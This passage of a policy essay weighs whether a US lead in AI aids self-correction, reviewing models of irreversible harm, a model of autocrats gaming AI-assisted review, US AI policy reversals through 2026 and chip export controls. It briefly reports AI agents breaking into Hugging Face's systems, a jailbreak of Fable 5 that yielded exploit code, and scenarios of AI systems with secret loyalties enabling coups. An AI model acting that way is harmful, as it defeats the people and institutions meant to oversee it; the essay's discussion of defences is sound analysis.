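(The figures are lower for short windows only because they cover fewer years. A short window isn't safer, and the yearly risk could well be higher.)

If the window closes after three years, both countries face the same 14.3%, so the ability to correct errors gives no advantage. If the window lasts five years, correction gives a small advantage, which grows as the window lengthens. The argument therefore depends on how fast AI is improving and how fast Washington changes its policies.

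The window also depends partly on what governments and companies do. They can lengthen it by keeping the weights of dangerous models private or by testing models before release so that the first sign of trouble comes earlier, and they can shorten it by racing.

### Losing the power to correct

The examples also assume that the country will still be able to correct itself. According to Chaloupek's (2004) review of Offe's collected essays, *Herausforderungen der Demokratie*, Offe worried that political elites who had won power through a majority would then entrench themselves. He held that majorities can decide legitimately only within a secure legal structure that they aren't free to vote away.

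AI could help a government weaken that structure gradually. *AI Governance under Political Turnover* (Peterson, 2026) presents a mathematical model of one way this might happen. The model covers AI that governments use in their own administration, so its results don't apply directly to safety rules for AI companies.

An agency that uses a language model to help make decisions must be able to defend those decisions in court. It therefore sets thresholds, standard reasons and record-keeping rules, and uses them to decide whether each proposed action passes review or gets flagged. This makes it easier to catch officials who break the law, but it also creates a stable boundary between what passes and what doesn't, which people inside the government can learn. Peterson calls this boundary the alignment surface, although the term has nothing to do with making AI systems safe.

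The model has three stages:

1. Laws and long-term investments fix the safeguards, such as limits on who can submit proposals for review and how quickly courts can reverse an abuse.
2. Under pressure to cut costs, institutions choose how much government work to run through AI-assisted review (the scale, *x*) and how far to standardise that review (the codification, *s*). A larger scale requires more codification, because there aren't enough human reviewers to handle all the doubtful cases.
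3. A new executive inherits the system. With some probability, the new executive is an autocrat.

The autocrat can try to escape democratic constraints by breaking the law openly, and succeeds with probability *F*₀. Codification reduces this probability, since good records expose violations. Alternatively, the autocrat can stay within the rules and look for actions in legally contested territory that weaken oversight but pass review. Officials draft a measure, see whether it gets a flag, rewrite it and try again. Their chance of success is 1 − e^(−μ), where

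μ = μ₀ + η*xs*.

Here μ₀ is the vulnerability that would exist without the standardised system, and η is lower when safeguards are stronger. The overall probability that democratic constraints fail under an autocrat is

*F* = 1 − (1 − *F*₀)e^(−μ).

More codification lowers *F*₀ but raises μ. Peterson assumes that codification brings diminishing returns against open abuse, because the early steps stop the most blatant violations. Extra codification can therefore switch from reducing the danger to increasing it, but only once. In a made-up example that satisfies Peterson's assumptions, *F*₀ = 0.5(1 − *s*)², μ₀ = 0 and η*x* = 0.5. With no codification, an autocrat succeeds half the time. The probability falls to about 32% when *s* is 0.55, then rises to about 39% when codification is complete.

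Peterson's other main result is about repair after a temporary push to modernise, which can take a government past the point where abuse within the rules becomes likely. When the pressure ends, a later democratic government may undo some of the standardisation, but stop when further rebuilding costs more than it seems to be worth. In Andrae's terms, some of the effect is irreversible in practice, even though no law prevents the government from reversing it.

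The model is theoretical, and Peterson doesn't estimate how large any of these effects are. Peterson acknowledges that the result could disappear if codification clarified the law fast enough to remove most of the contested territory. The result doesn't imply that governments should keep fewer records, because when Peterson separates the two parts of codification, better auditing always lowers the risk, while standardising the boundary raises it. The proposed remedies include limiting how often officials can resubmit a measure, separating the people who review it from those who carry it out, and making it easier to reverse abuses quickly. These take time to build, while agencies can adopt AI quickly.

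In the argument for an American lead, a change of government is the remedy for bad policy. The same election can also pass a well-meaning government's system to somebody who may abuse it, as in Peterson's model.

Peterson notes that an official who refuses an order or leaks a document can obstruct an autocrat, and that AI may make such people less important. *AI-Enabled Coups* (2025), by Tom Davidson, Lukas Finnveden and Rose Hadshar of the research organisation Forethought, argues more broadly that AI systems could replace the soldiers and civil servants whose cooperation a coup would otherwise need. It describes three main dangers. A head of state could staff the army and government with AI systems that are loyal to him personally. Somebody could build secret loyalties into systems that other people then rely on. Or a few people could have exclusive access to AI systems that are much better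 than anyone else's at tasks such as strategy or cyberattacks.

The suggested defences include rules against AI systems helping with coups, audits for hidden loyalties, and giving several independent bodies access to the most powerful systems. These have to be in place before anyone attempts a coup, because afterwards there may be nobody left with the power to introduce them. The analysis is based on scenarios and on how past coups worked, so it is much more useful for understanding how such a coup could happen than for estimating how likely it is. The likelihood in America depends partly on the condition of its democracy, which some researchers try to score every year.

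A longer American lead would give the country more time to notice bad policies and replace them. It would also give whoever controlled the leading systems more time without a foreign competitor of equal strength, which is when Forethought's concern about exclusive access applies most strongly. How many people and institutions inside the United States have access to the best systems may matter as much as the size of the lead.

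### Irreversibility in autocracies

Defenders of the argument can reply that irreversible effects are a problem for autocracies too. Neither the Chinese nor the American government can recall a published model. And if a small group in America used AI to take away everyone else's power to correct its mistakes, Americans would lose a power that, on premise 3, people in China already have less of. So the fact that some mistakes are permanent doesn't by itself remove America's relative advantage.

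Suppose, using the earlier numbers, that both countries start with the bad policy, and the United States replaces it after four years and China after six. Over ten years, the chance of permanent harm is 23.3% for American policy and 29.4% for Chinese policy. If the window closes after three years, both face 14.3%. If only timing differs, the faster country's risk is never higher than the slower one's. The United States would keep its advantage even with some risk of losing the power to correct. A 10% chance that the American correction never came would raise its ten-year risk to 25%, and that chance would have to reach about 36% for the two countries' risks to be equal. This comparison leaves out the harm of losing democracy.

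The reply depends on premise 3, since the advantage comes entirely from assuming that China is slower. Bobbio (1984), in *Die Mehrheitsregel*, a chapter in a book edited by Guggenberger and Offe, points out that majority voting isn't confined to democracies, and cites Aristotle on its use in oligarchies. A small ruling committee can also vote down a leader's policy or change its mind. The reply also assumes that the two countries start with equally bad policies and that the American correction lasts. If American policy alternated while China kept a mediocre one, the earlier comparison of 21.8% with 18.3% would favour China.

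Even if all the assumptions hold, the reply gives people a reason to prefer an American lead only when the window is longer than the American lag, and a 23.3% chance of permanent harm would still be terrible. It also gives the United States no reason to race if racing would shorten the window, because the advantage disappears once the window is as short as the lag.

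## The record of American reversals on AI safety

The American record since 2019 is more complicated than the invented examples, in which a country replaces a bad policy once and then keeps the better one. There were nine main decisions about federal oversight of AI, eight of them by Trump or his officials. In the table, a "sign of error" means public evidence, before the decision, that the existing policy was failing.

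| Decision | Stated reason | Sign of error beforehand | Legal instrument | Time taken | What changed in practice |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 11 February 2019: Trump starts the American AI Initiative | Keep American leadership in AI | None | Executive order | No earlier order to replace | Federal research and coordination, with no duties for developers |
| 30 October 2023: Biden's Executive Order 14110 | Safe, secure and trustworthy AI | Researchers' warnings, but no major accident | Executive order, backed in part by the Defense Production Act | 11 months after ChatGPT's release | Developers of the largest models had to report safety test results |
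| 20 and 23 January 2025: Trump cancels and replaces Biden's order | Too much regulation was slowing innovation | Forecasts of harm to innovation | Two executive orders | First four days of the term | The reporting duty ended and agencies reviewed earlier work |
| 23 July 2025: AI Action Plan | Win the global AI race | None | Policy plan without legal force | Six months | Mostly instructions to agencies |
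| 11 December 2025: Trump's order against state AI laws | One national policy | Complaints about a patchwork of state laws | Executive order | Five months after the Senate rejected a freeze | A Justice Department task force to sue states |
| 2 June 2026: Executive Order 14409 | New national security considerations | Hacking skills of Claude Mythos Preview | Executive order with voluntary terms | About two months | Companies could give the government up to 30 days' early access |
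| 12 June 2026: limits on Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5 | National security | Report of a way around Fable 5's safeguards | Private letter under export rules | Shortly after release | Anthropic took both models offline worldwide |
| 30 June 2026: end of those limits | New safeguards | Loss of service for everyone, Americans included | Second thoughts by letter, with conditions | 18 days | Fable 5 returned to the public |
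| 29 September 2026: White House accord | Control and audit of frontier models | Break-in by AI agents in July | Voluntary accord | More than two months, with standards due by 31 January 2027 | Six companies promised controls and audits |

The table omits most of what Trump signed on AI. *President Trump's AI Strategy and Action Plan*, a White House web page, lists 13 executive orders between February 2019 and June 2026. Most promote AI, speed up data centre construction or cover the government's own use of the technology.

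### Biden's order and its cancellation

*America Hurdles Towards a New, Uncertain Future in AI* (National Law Review, 2025) describes Trump's 2019 order on AI as long and detailed, combining support for innovation with explicit protections for privacy and civil liberties. The order put no duties on AI developers. Biden left it in place when he took office in 2021, so the first change of party in the White House after 2019 brought no reversal on AI.

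Biden's order used the Defense Production Act, a Korean War law that gives presidents some power over private industry, to require reports from AI developers. Any company training a model with more than 10²⁶ computing operations, a level that few if any models had reached, had to tell the government how it protected the model's weights and what its safety tests had found. The order did not give the government power to block a release. Most of it was addressed to federal agencies, which had to appoint chief AI officers and write guidelines on security and risk.

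Trump cancelled Biden's executive order on AI within hours of taking office, as he had promised during the campaign. According to the Cato Institute, a libertarian think tank, he said the order regulated too heavily and slowed American innovation during a race with China. Three days later he signed a replacement. Its policy section was a single sentence about keeping America's "global AI dominance", while Biden's ran to 1,345 words by National Law Review's count. Trump also told agencies to look for anything done under Biden's order that might hinder the new policy, and to suspend, revise or rescind it.

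The best defence of cancelling Biden's order is that the order was overreach. *Trump’s Big, Bold AI Gamble* (2025), from the conservative American Enterprise Institute, calls it a top-down, one-size-fits-all measure that threatened to stifle innovation and invite regulatory capture, in which big companies shape the rules to suit themselves. Regulatory capture is a real risk, because a large company can afford a compliance department and may welcome rules that a smaller rival can't afford to follow.

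But AEI's claim is about what the order threatened to do. Neither AEI nor Cato identifies a model that the order delayed or a company that it drove out of the market, and the reporting duty covered only the largest models. A forecast of harm isn't a sign that the order was a mistake, so the cancellation fails the test for self-correction, even if Trump turns out to have been right. But Biden had also acted on forecasts, before any major accident, so anyone who excuses one president for acting early should excuse the other.

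Critics of the cancellation also made predictions. Suresh Venkatasubramanian, who had helped write an earlier Biden White House document on AI and civil rights, told IAPP, an association of privacy professionals, that it would embolden companies to pause safety measures and resist working with safety institutes abroad. He called it "a live experiment" in whether companies would govern themselves. Dewey also thought of policies as experiments, but he wanted people to watch the results. Trump's order did not specify what result would count as failure, and the cancellation ended the reports that would have supplied some of the evidence.

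### What survived, and the order against state laws

Much of the work done under Biden's order remained in place after the order was cancelled. By January 2025 agencies had finished many of the reports and recommendations Biden had requested. Shaundra Watson of the Business Software Alliance, a trade group, told IAPP that these would probably stay in place unless agencies made an effort to replace them. The National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) had already published guidance on managing the risks of AI, and companies could keep using it. But the reporting duty ended at once, as did work on rules that agencies had proposed but not completed.

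The federal government also kept its testing agreements with Anthropic and OpenAI. According to the Congressional Research Service's *Controlling Advanced Artificial Intelligence* (2026), these gave NIST access to major new models before and after release. They didn't cover every frontier company or require anyone to publish the results. Because they were agreements with companies, they didn't depend on an order signed by Biden.

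Cancelling an order therefore does more damage to continuing duties than to completed work. This is a problem for the argument about correction, because officials need a continuing flow of information to notice that something has gone wrong. A later president can order new reports, but can't easily recover what companies would have disclosed in the meantime.

Still, policy changed less than the rhetoric suggested. Cameron Kerry of the Brookings Institution told IAPP that Biden's order broadly resembled the AI orders from Trump's first term. The July 2025 Action Plan kept CAISI, the federal AI testing body, working on national security risks in frontier models. AGORA's *2025 AI Action Plan* (2025), an entry in an archive of AI policies, classifies the plan as applying mainly to the government rather than to companies.

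In February 2025, National Law Review suggested that the states might fill gaps left by the new policy. State legislators had introduced more than 1,000 AI bills in recent years, by Cato's count. Republicans in Congress tried to withhold some federal funding from states that regulated AI, because they thought 50 different sets of rules would complicate compliance and slow innovation. The Senate removed the provision almost unanimously. Five months later, in December, Trump signed an order directing the Justice Department to challenge some of the same state laws.

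A patchwork of laws does cost companies money, but nobody had shown that state rules were causing serious harm, and the Senate vote, the closest thing to a public verdict, had gone the other way. The order also threatened a useful source of evidence, because officials can compare results when states try different rules but can't do so under a single national policy.

### Claude Mythos Preview and the order of June 2026

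The April release of Claude Mythos Preview seems to have helped bring about the June order. Cameron reported that the release partly inspired an earlier draft order on AI safety, which Trump backed away from shortly before signing the June one. The signed order is also mostly about hacking, the skill that led Anthropic to hold Mythos back.

Officials had considered a much stronger measure. Kevin Hassett, director of the National Economic Council, said the administration was looking at requiring AI models to undergo an evaluation like the Food and Drug Administration's. According to The Week's *Where does the Trump administration really stand on AI?*, the idea seemed to fizzle out as AI's advocates worried that White House evaluation could stifle development.

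The signed text, Federal Register's *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (2026), contains no admission of error. Trump begins by crediting his administration with "slashing the bureaucratic constraints" that Biden had placed on developers. He then says that advanced AI introduces "new national security considerations". The procedure works as follows:

1. The National Security Agency (NSA) uses classified tests of hacking ability to decide which systems count as "covered frontier models".
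2. A developer can ask the government whether a model still under development meets the definition.
3. If it does, the developer can give the government access for up to 30 days before releasing the model to other trusted partners.
4. The government and the developer choose those partners together.

The 30 days come before the release to trusted partners, so the government could have longer than that before a public launch. But a developer can skip the whole procedure, and Trump specified that nothing in this part of the order authorises a mandatory licence or permit. Officials had until 1 August to work out the details, and the private framework that Nolan reported resulted from a meeting on 4 August.

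The order only partly addresses the warning from Mythos. The Congressional Research Service points out that leading developers could decline to take part, officials could define the covered models too narrowly, and the review could be too short to find the risks. It also sees a shift from safety, such as making AI systems follow human values, towards security against threats such as cyberattacks. A model that helped somebody make a biological weapon but was poor at hacking might fall outside the scheme. The White House had also cut major parts of the Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency, which has several tasks under the order.

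Saif Khan, a technology adviser in the Biden administration, told Politico that the order's voluntary security tests before release were not new: "That is the thing that the Biden administration was doing." The testing did begin under Biden, and it mostly survived under Trump, who never cancelled the agreements behind it. But the June order did not bring back Biden's compulsory reports on the largest models, which Trump had abolished.

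Observers disagree about whether the order was a reversal. Cameron described a fundamental shift, while the Congressional Research Service thought the order broadly continued an existing approach of voluntary tests and partnerships. Steve Bannon, a former Trump adviser, said this was the first time a structure and a process had been put on paper. According to The Week, The Atlantic found the order "relatively toothless" but meaningful, because Trump had earlier signalled that he would stay out of the industry's way.

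### The suspension of Claude Fable 5

Ten days after signing the voluntary order, the Trump administration imposed a mandatory requirement. On 12 June 2026 the Commerce Department told Anthropic that it needed a licence to let any foreign national, inside or outside the United States, use two new models. These were Fable 5, which Anthropic had released to the public with safeguards against misuse, and Mythos 5, a successor to Mythos Preview that Anthropic offered to a much smaller group.

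Anthropic couldn't check its users' nationalities in real time, so it switched off both models for everybody. The government caused the suspension, but it was worldwide because of how Anthropic complied. Both sides agree on the basic facts. Bloomberg's *Anthropic Shuts Down Mythos Access After Sweeping US Order* (2026) cites a US official who confirmed the letter, and Jeffrey Kessler, the head of the Commerce Department's export-control bureau, later defended it before Congress.

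Anthropic and the government disagreed about whether the danger justified suspending access to Fable 5. Anthropic said in its *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026) that it understood the government had heard of a jailbreak, a way around a model's safeguards. It said it had seen the method find only a few minor, known vulnerabilities, and that other public models, including OpenAI's GPT-5.5, could find them too. It complained that the government had given it only verbal evidence. A senior official quoted in Fox Business' *Trump admin says Anthropic's 'recklessness' triggered export controls on latest AI models* blamed the company's response to the problem.

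Anthropic had a commercial interest in playing down the danger, and its later account makes it sound a little more serious. Thomas, Freifeld and Seetharaman reported for Reuters on 30 June that researchers at Amazon had found the method, and that in one case Fable 5 had produced code showing how to exploit a vulnerability. Anthropic responded with a safeguard that blocks the behaviour described in Amazon's report and passes those requests to an older model.

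The government lifted the controls in stages. On 26 June Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick let certain trusted partners use Mythos 5, saying that "appropriate safeguards" were in place (Reddie 2026, *Commerce Eased Its Block on Anthropic's Mythos, But Major Questions Remain*). He lifted the remaining controls on 30 June, 18 days after imposing them, and Fable 5 was available again the next day. In return, Anthropic agreed to report malicious activity and to work with the government on protocols for these and future models. Lutnick reserved the right to reimpose the licence requirement. Also in June, OpenAI delayed the full launch of GPT-5.6 at the government's request and limited access to vetted partners.

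After this, companies had reason to treat the voluntary framework as not fully voluntary. At a House hearing in July, a congressman asked how the government could compel the next company to come forward. Kessler replied that companies now knew his bureau had "tools at our disposal" if they ignored the path in the June order. He also said that other agencies hadn't reviewed the letter and hadn't needed to. S&P Global (2026) reports that Gregory Meeks, the committee's senior Democrat, objected to making major policy through private letters to single companies.

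The legal basis was also shaky. The letter cited a rule about military-intelligence users from particular countries, such as China and Russia, but the letter covered foreign nationals of every country. Harvard Law Review's *Is Access to Fable an Export?* also questions whether letting someone send questions to a model counts as exporting it, since the user never receives the weights or source code. The government might have had a clearer route under a Biden-era export rule that would have created a control category for model weights, but Trump's Commerce Department rescinded it in May 2025. That reversal supports critics of policy volatility, because it removed a tool that officials might have wanted a year later.

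Even so, the episode is evidence that America corrects itself. Officials acted within days of the release and backed down within three weeks, much faster than any electoral cycle. They could do this because people reached Fable 5 through servers that Anthropic could switch off. In Collingridge's terms, the release was corrigible, whereas a letter to the developer of an open-weight model would have come too late. Isaac Harris of the Frontier Security Institute, a nonprofit, raised a related problem by asking how the administration would handle equally dangerous Chinese models with fewer safeguards.

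### The accord and what has followed it

In July 2026 OpenAI's AI agents broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, and by early August Nolan was reporting more hacks by agents. The worry about Mythos was mainly what people might do with it, but here the AI systems themselves had entered places they weren't supposed to.

Under the White House accord of 29 September, according to Arnold & Porter, the six companies promise internal controls that monitor what their models can do and whether they behave as intended, both during training and after release. The controls should cover biological, chemical and hacking threats, and should ensure that models do not break into systems in unintended ways. The accord therefore covers more of the earlier AI safety agenda than the June order does.

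The agreement between the White House and major AI developers is still a promise. Duball's *White House, major AI developers reach 'morally binding' safety commitments* describes it as a continuation of self-regulation, and the companies will choose and pay their own auditors. The signatories say it may make sense to turn the steps into law over time.

The administration has since added some structure and deadlines. The White House's AI task force formally adopted its charter in mid-October (Gold 2026, *White House's AI task force gets to work*). On 3 December its members met the six companies to set the accord's dates, and the companies also agreed to announce by the end of the year how they would put the internal controls in place, CNA reported. The correction lag, from the July break-in to the January due date for the minimum standards, is more than six months. The accord provides no penalty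 for missing the dates, though Arnold & Porter's lawyers think a company that broke its public promises could face lawsuits or action by regulators.

### What the courts have changed

Courts have had little effect on these decisions. Their clearest effect was in a dispute between Anthropic and the Pentagon. Anthropic had refused to let the military use its models for mass domestic surveillance or fully autonomous weapons, and in March 2026 Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth labelled the company a supply-chain risk, which stopped contractors from using its AI in military work. Anthropic filed two challenges, according to News Anyway's *Anthropic Fable 5 Export Controls Lifted After White House Talks* (2026). An appeals court in Washington refused on 8 April to suspend the label, but a federal judge paused it with a preliminary injunction. The underlying case was still going in early July.

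The injunction is relevant to Grunewald's second point, that American courts can stop people from using AI to concentrate power. It gave some protection to a company that had refused to help with mass surveillance. But it was temporary, and it concerned the government's treatment of one supplier, not its rules for frontier models.

The suspension of Fable 5 shows how hard it is for courts to review controls that last only weeks. Legion Legaltech, a legal technology company, sued the government on 23 June, 11 days after the controls were imposed, arguing among other things that the model's output was protected informational material. Lutnick lifted the controls a week later, citing safeguards rather than the lawsuit. A government that imposes controls by private letter and withdraws them within weeks may never have to defend them in court.

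Courts have even less of a role in voluntary arrangements, since a company that has agreed to something has little reason to sue over it. Trump's June order also states that it creates no rights enforceable against the government. None of the nine decisions was a statute or a final agency rule, so nobody had to justify them as an agency must when it changes a rule.

### How many decisions pass the test

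Seven of the nine decisions need testing. The other two don't, because the 2019 order had nothing to correct and the Action Plan carried out the policy of January 2025.

The order of 2 June 2026 and the September accord count at least partly as corrections, because each followed a warning and addressed it, though only with voluntary measures. The suspension of Fable 5 and its later lifting add at least one more. If the jailbreak was a serious danger, the suspension corrected a policy that had let companies release whatever they liked; if not, lifting the suspension corrected a mistake. Someone who thinks the danger was real but the remedy too broad could count both. That makes three or four corrections, all between June and September 2026.

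Only Trump's cancellation of Biden's order in January 2025 looks like oscillation. It followed a change of party, fulfilled a campaign promise, and was timed to the inauguration rather than to any event in AI. It is a single reversal so far, unlike the repeated reversals over union notices, and whether more follow depends on the next president. Biden's order and Trump's order against state laws were neither oscillation nor corrections prompted by evidence. Biden acted ahead of the evidence and left the earlier order in place, and Trump extended his existing policy.

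This count depends on what one accepts as a sign of error and as an answer to it. Requiring the new policy to be binding and in force would exclude the June order and the accord, leaving one or two corrections. Accepting forecasts as signs of error would add the January 2025 cancellation, because of the fears for innovation, and perhaps the December order, because of the many state bills. By the same standard, Biden's order would count too, since researchers had warned of the dangers, and so would almost every other policy change. A supporter of either president can make the other side look worse only by accepting one set of forecasts and ignoring the other.

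The timing is less open to dispute. Every decision that can reasonably be called a correction came under the same president, before the November 2026 elections. The only decision that followed a change of president is among those that fit the description least. The record so far supports the idea that an American administration can change its mind after a warning, but a government that never faces a competitive election can do that too. There is much less support for the idea that elections correct AI policy.

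## Two case studies of unstable policy: chip exports and the federal testing body

Critics of policy volatility believe that constant change wears down the people and organisations that carry out a policy. The test for self-correction doesn't settle whether they are right, but two parts of American AI policy have changed often enough to check. These are export controls on advanced chips, Washington's main tool for keeping its lead, and the small federal body that tests AI models, now called CAISI.

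### Chip controls up to 2024

Developers need thousands of specialised chips to train a frontier model, and Nvidia, a California company, designs most of the best ones. The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS), part of the Commerce Department, decides which of these chips companies may sell abroad.

In his first term, Trump restricted sales of American technology to the Chinese telecoms company Huawei. In October 2022 Biden's officials went much further and required a licence to sell China any chip above set performance limits. Nvidia responded with slower chips that fell just under the limits. BIS lowered the limits in October 2023, and Nvidia designed another chip, the H20, to fit under the new limits.

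In October 2023, BIS also tried to stop Chinese companies from getting chips through other countries. Its rule covered chips shipped anywhere in the world "for an entity" with headquarters in China, but didn't make clear whether this included chips that a Chinese company rents over the internet, for example in a Malaysian data centre.

### Six decisions in two years

Until then, policy had moved in one direction under presidents of both parties. Between January 2025 and November 2026 it changed direction twice.

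| Date | Decision | China's access to chips |
|---|---|---|
| January 2025 | Biden's diffusion rule limits chip sales to most of the world | Tighter |
| April 2025 | Nvidia needs a licence to sell China the H20 | Tighter |
| May 2025 | BIS drops the diffusion rule | Looser |
| July 2025 | The government promises licences for the H20 | Looser |
| December 2025 | Trump allows sales of the more powerful H200 | Looser |
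| November 2026 | BIS restricts the renting of chips abroad | Tighter |

Biden's diffusion rule came out a week before he left office. According to Digital Policy Alert's *Issued Interim Final Rule on Artificial Intelligence Diffusion Export*, it exempted 18 allies, capped chip sales to about 120 countries, and barred sales to China, Russia, Iran and North Korea. The law firm Steptoe notes that it would also have imposed the first export controls on model weights.

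On 13 May 2025, two days before companies had to comply, the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) announced that it would withdraw the rule, saying it would have stifled American innovation (*Department of Commerce Announces Rescission of Biden-Era Artificial Intelligence Diffusion Rule*, 2025). Officials also said the rule would harm relations with other countries, and some allies had protested. But the main requirements never took effect, so the withdrawal, like the cancellation of Biden's safety order, was based on a forecast rather than on observed results.

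BIS promised a replacement, which took eighteen months. In the meantime it declined to enforce the old diffusion rule, whose text stayed in the regulations. According to Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026), parts of the rule had restated older guidance, and companies could no longer tell whether those parts still applied.

The H20 changed status faster. In April 2025 the government told Nvidia it needed a licence to export the H20, citing the risk that the chips would end up in a Chinese supercomputer. Nvidia wrote off $4.5 billion. In July the government said it would grant the licences, and Lutnick linked the change to a trade deal over rare-earth magnets. A trade deal may be a good reason to sell chips, but it isn't evidence that the government had been wrong about the supercomputer risk.

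In December Trump went further and allowed sales of the H200, a much more powerful chip. The decision followed months of lobbying by Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, according to Lau, Frame and colleagues (2026) in *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup*. The formal rule, issued in January 2026, required independent testing of the chips in the United States and required Chinese buyers to screen their own customers, according to Nextgov's *Lawmakers worry over new rule that will allow sales of Nvidia’s H200* (2026). China could buy no more than half as many chips as Nvidia sold in America, and the US government would take up to 25% of the revenue, according to the Washington Examiner's *White House approves Nvidia chip sales to China despite bipartisan concerns*.

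Trump was president for the last five of the six decisions, so they don't count as oscillation between administrations. Policy can evidently swing back and forth without an election.

### What officials could still call back

The H200 decision shows how much can depend on whether licensed chips are actually delivered. Chip companies asked to sell China 3.4 million chips between December 2025 and May 2026, and BIS approved 879,868 of them, about a quarter. The public learned these numbers only on 19 November 2026, when Brian Mast, the Republican chairman of the House Foreign Affairs Committee, used a power in the 2018 export control law to publish the records. The approved buyers included companies that the Pentagon lists as Chinese military companies, according to the committee's *Chairman Brian Mast Exercises Legislative Authority to Publicly Release AI Chip License* (2026).

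Outlook India's *US Approved 879,000 AI Chips To China* (2026) gives figures for four buyers on that list: 150,000 chips for Tencent, 75,000 for Alibaba, 43,000 for Baidu and 4,000 for the carmaker BYD. Together they make up 31% of the total. Chris McGuire, a former US official, called this "astonishing" and questioned whether the Commerce Department had seriously reviewed the security risks. The department replied that its January rule had added security requirements, but the rule also had BIS decide licences case by case instead of presuming refusal.

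Lau and colleagues report that none of the approved chips had shipped as of May. In July Kessler, the head of BIS, told Congress that shipments had begun but were "very few", according to Shepardson and Freifeld of Reuters. Nvidia has since stopped shipping the H200 to China. So most of the decision remained reversible for at least seven months. American officials deserve little credit for this, since Beijing had discouraged its own companies from buying.

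American officials can easily cancel an unused export licence, but they can't go into a Chinese data centre and take back a delivered chip, and they may not know where it is. *Jensen Huang meets Senate scrutiny over AI and national security* (Mollman, 2026) reports that on 3 December 2026 Huang told the Senate Banking Committee he believed people were smuggling computers with Nvidia chips into China. He maintained that Nvidia had followed the rules.

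Rented chips fall somewhere between the two. The owner of a data centre can cut off a Chinese customer in minutes, as Anthropic cut off the users of Fable 5, but the customer keeps any model it has already trained. In Collingridge's terms, renting is easier to correct than selling. Washington nevertheless licensed sales in 2026 and then restricted rentals.

### Do looser sales help the United States?

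The administration defends the H200 sales by pointing out that the chips are generations behind the newest ones, according to Axios' *GOP effort to thwart chip sales to China gains steam* (2026). Ron Wright, co-founder of an AI industry coalition, makes a broader case in Washington Examiner's *America won’t win the AI race by ceding markets* (2026):

- After the 2022 controls, China sped up its efforts to make its own chips, and Huawei's now power major training systems.
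- Chinese developers who couldn't get the best hardware learned to build competitive models with less of it.
- Countries that can't buy American systems will buy Chinese ones and build their own software around them, which makes it hard to win them back.
- Chip companies use foreign sales to pay for research, so lost sales slow the next generation of American chips.

Wright's coalition represents companies with a commercial interest, but his first point is important. If the controls did speed up China's chip industry, then tight policy has irreversible effects too, because a later president who lifted the controls could not take away Huawei's expertise in chip design.

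The same point weakens his conclusion, however. China was spending heavily on its own chip industry well before 2022, and its companies have now come far enough that the government has little reason to stop just because Nvidia is selling again. Looser sales may give China more computing power without removing its own chipmakers. Wright's third argument is about other countries, so it supports lifting Biden's caps on some 120 of them much better than it supports selling H200s to Tencent.

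Opponents of the sales say China lacks computing power above all. Mast told a hearing in January that China would probably overtake the US if it could buy Nvidia's chips freely. The expert witnesses didn't think China was about to take the lead, but they warned that the sales could greatly help its AI industry and its military, Nextgov reports.

BIS rates chips by total processing performance (TPP), which combines how many calculations a chip does per second with how precise they are. The H200 scores 15,832, and Nvidia's B300, a chip from the next generation, scores 54,000. A buyer therefore needs about 3.4 H200s to match one B300 by this measure, which costs more in electricity and wiring but can be done. If all 879,868 approved chips were H200s, they would match about 258,000 B300s. The age of the chips is therefore only a partial defence of approvals on this scale.

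The case against the sales seems to weaken as China becomes able to make enough good chips itself. But frequent changes are hard to defend whether one supports or opposes the sales. A Chinese company that lost access to the H20 in April 2025 and regained it in July has learned not to depend on Nvidia, which is the lesson Wright wanted to avoid teaching. Opponents of the sales did not get a reliable barrier either.

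### The rule on renting chips

Chinese companies that couldn't buy the best chips could apparently rent them. National Law Review's *BIS Buys a New Toaster* (2026) describes how demand moved from China to its neighbours, until Malaysia, Singapore, Indonesia and Thailand ranked among the top importers of advanced AI chips. The article compares the withdrawal of the diffusion rule to a housemate throwing out a struggling toaster before buying a new one.

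The new rule took effect on 19 November 2026. A supplier now has to work through roughly these steps:

1. It asks the foreign data centre who its customers are and who owns them.
2. It adds up the computing power that the data centre, along with any others linked to it, provides to companies based in China or other countries under a US arms embargo.
3. If the total is more than 12 million TPP, which takes about 758 H200s, it needs a licence.
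4. If the data centre won't answer, BIS presumes that the supplier knew of a violation, unless the supplier can resolve the doubt before going ahead.

The threshold is less than half the amount that Biden's rule would have let a customer import each year without a licence. The 150,000 chips that BIS approved for Tencent, about half from Nvidia and half from AMD, have roughly 230 times the computing power that would trigger the new rule if Tencent rented it in Malaysia. The two decisions don't contradict each other legally, because buying the chips and renting that much computing power both require a licence, but it's hard to see one consistent view of the danger behind them.

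The rule also reaches some chips that had already left the United States. According to National Law Review's *BIS Targets Remote Access to Advanced Computing* (2026), a data centre may need permission if it starts serving Chinese customers above the threshold with chips it already has. Those already doing so have 90 days, until 17 February 2027, to obtain a licence. The rule can therefore partly reverse an earlier mistake, if foreign data centres obey. It doesn't cover chips inside the United States, which a Chinese company could apparently still rent.

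For companies, the most troubling part is that BIS now maintains the 2023 rule covered some rentals all along, including cases where a Chinese company used more than half of a data centre's computing power. BIS had previously advised that providing computing power over the internet wasn't subject to export controls, yet it now asks companies that broke the rule to report themselves. WilmerHale's *US Government Restricts Remote Access To Advanced AI Chips* (2026) adds that BIS had earlier supported a bill to give it authority over remote access, apparently because it thought it had none. Congress hasn't passed the bill, so the new rule may not survive a lawsuit.

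Government agencies were divided as well. The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) issued the rule, but the Treasury and the National Security Council wrote and directed it, according to *BIS Issues Rule Addressing Remote Access to American Super Intelligence Technology* (BIS, 2026). The rule also formally deleted the control category for model weights, five months after the dispute over Fable 5 had shown that the government might want one.

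Despite these problems, the rule passes the test for self-correction. Chinese companies were visibly getting around the controls, and it addresses the way they did so. It is less clear what prompted the rule. The New York Times reported on 29 October that US intelligence officials believed a former executive of Megaspeed, a Singapore data centre company and major Nvidia customer, was a Chinese intelligence asset with a close relationship to Huang. The rule came out less than three weeks later, and less than two weeks after the midterm elections. But lawyers had long expected it, so officials must have begun work earlier.

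The Megaspeed case is better evidence for the value of a free press. Commerce Department agents had spent months investigating the company for suspected smuggling before the case moved to the Justice Department in late 2025. On 23 November 2026, 25 days after the Times story, the Commerce Department added Megaspeed to its list of restricted companies. A department spokesman said it had followed proper procedure throughout. Publicity led to the restriction after months of investigation had not, but the chips Megaspeed had already received could not be recovered.

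### Congress and the defence bill

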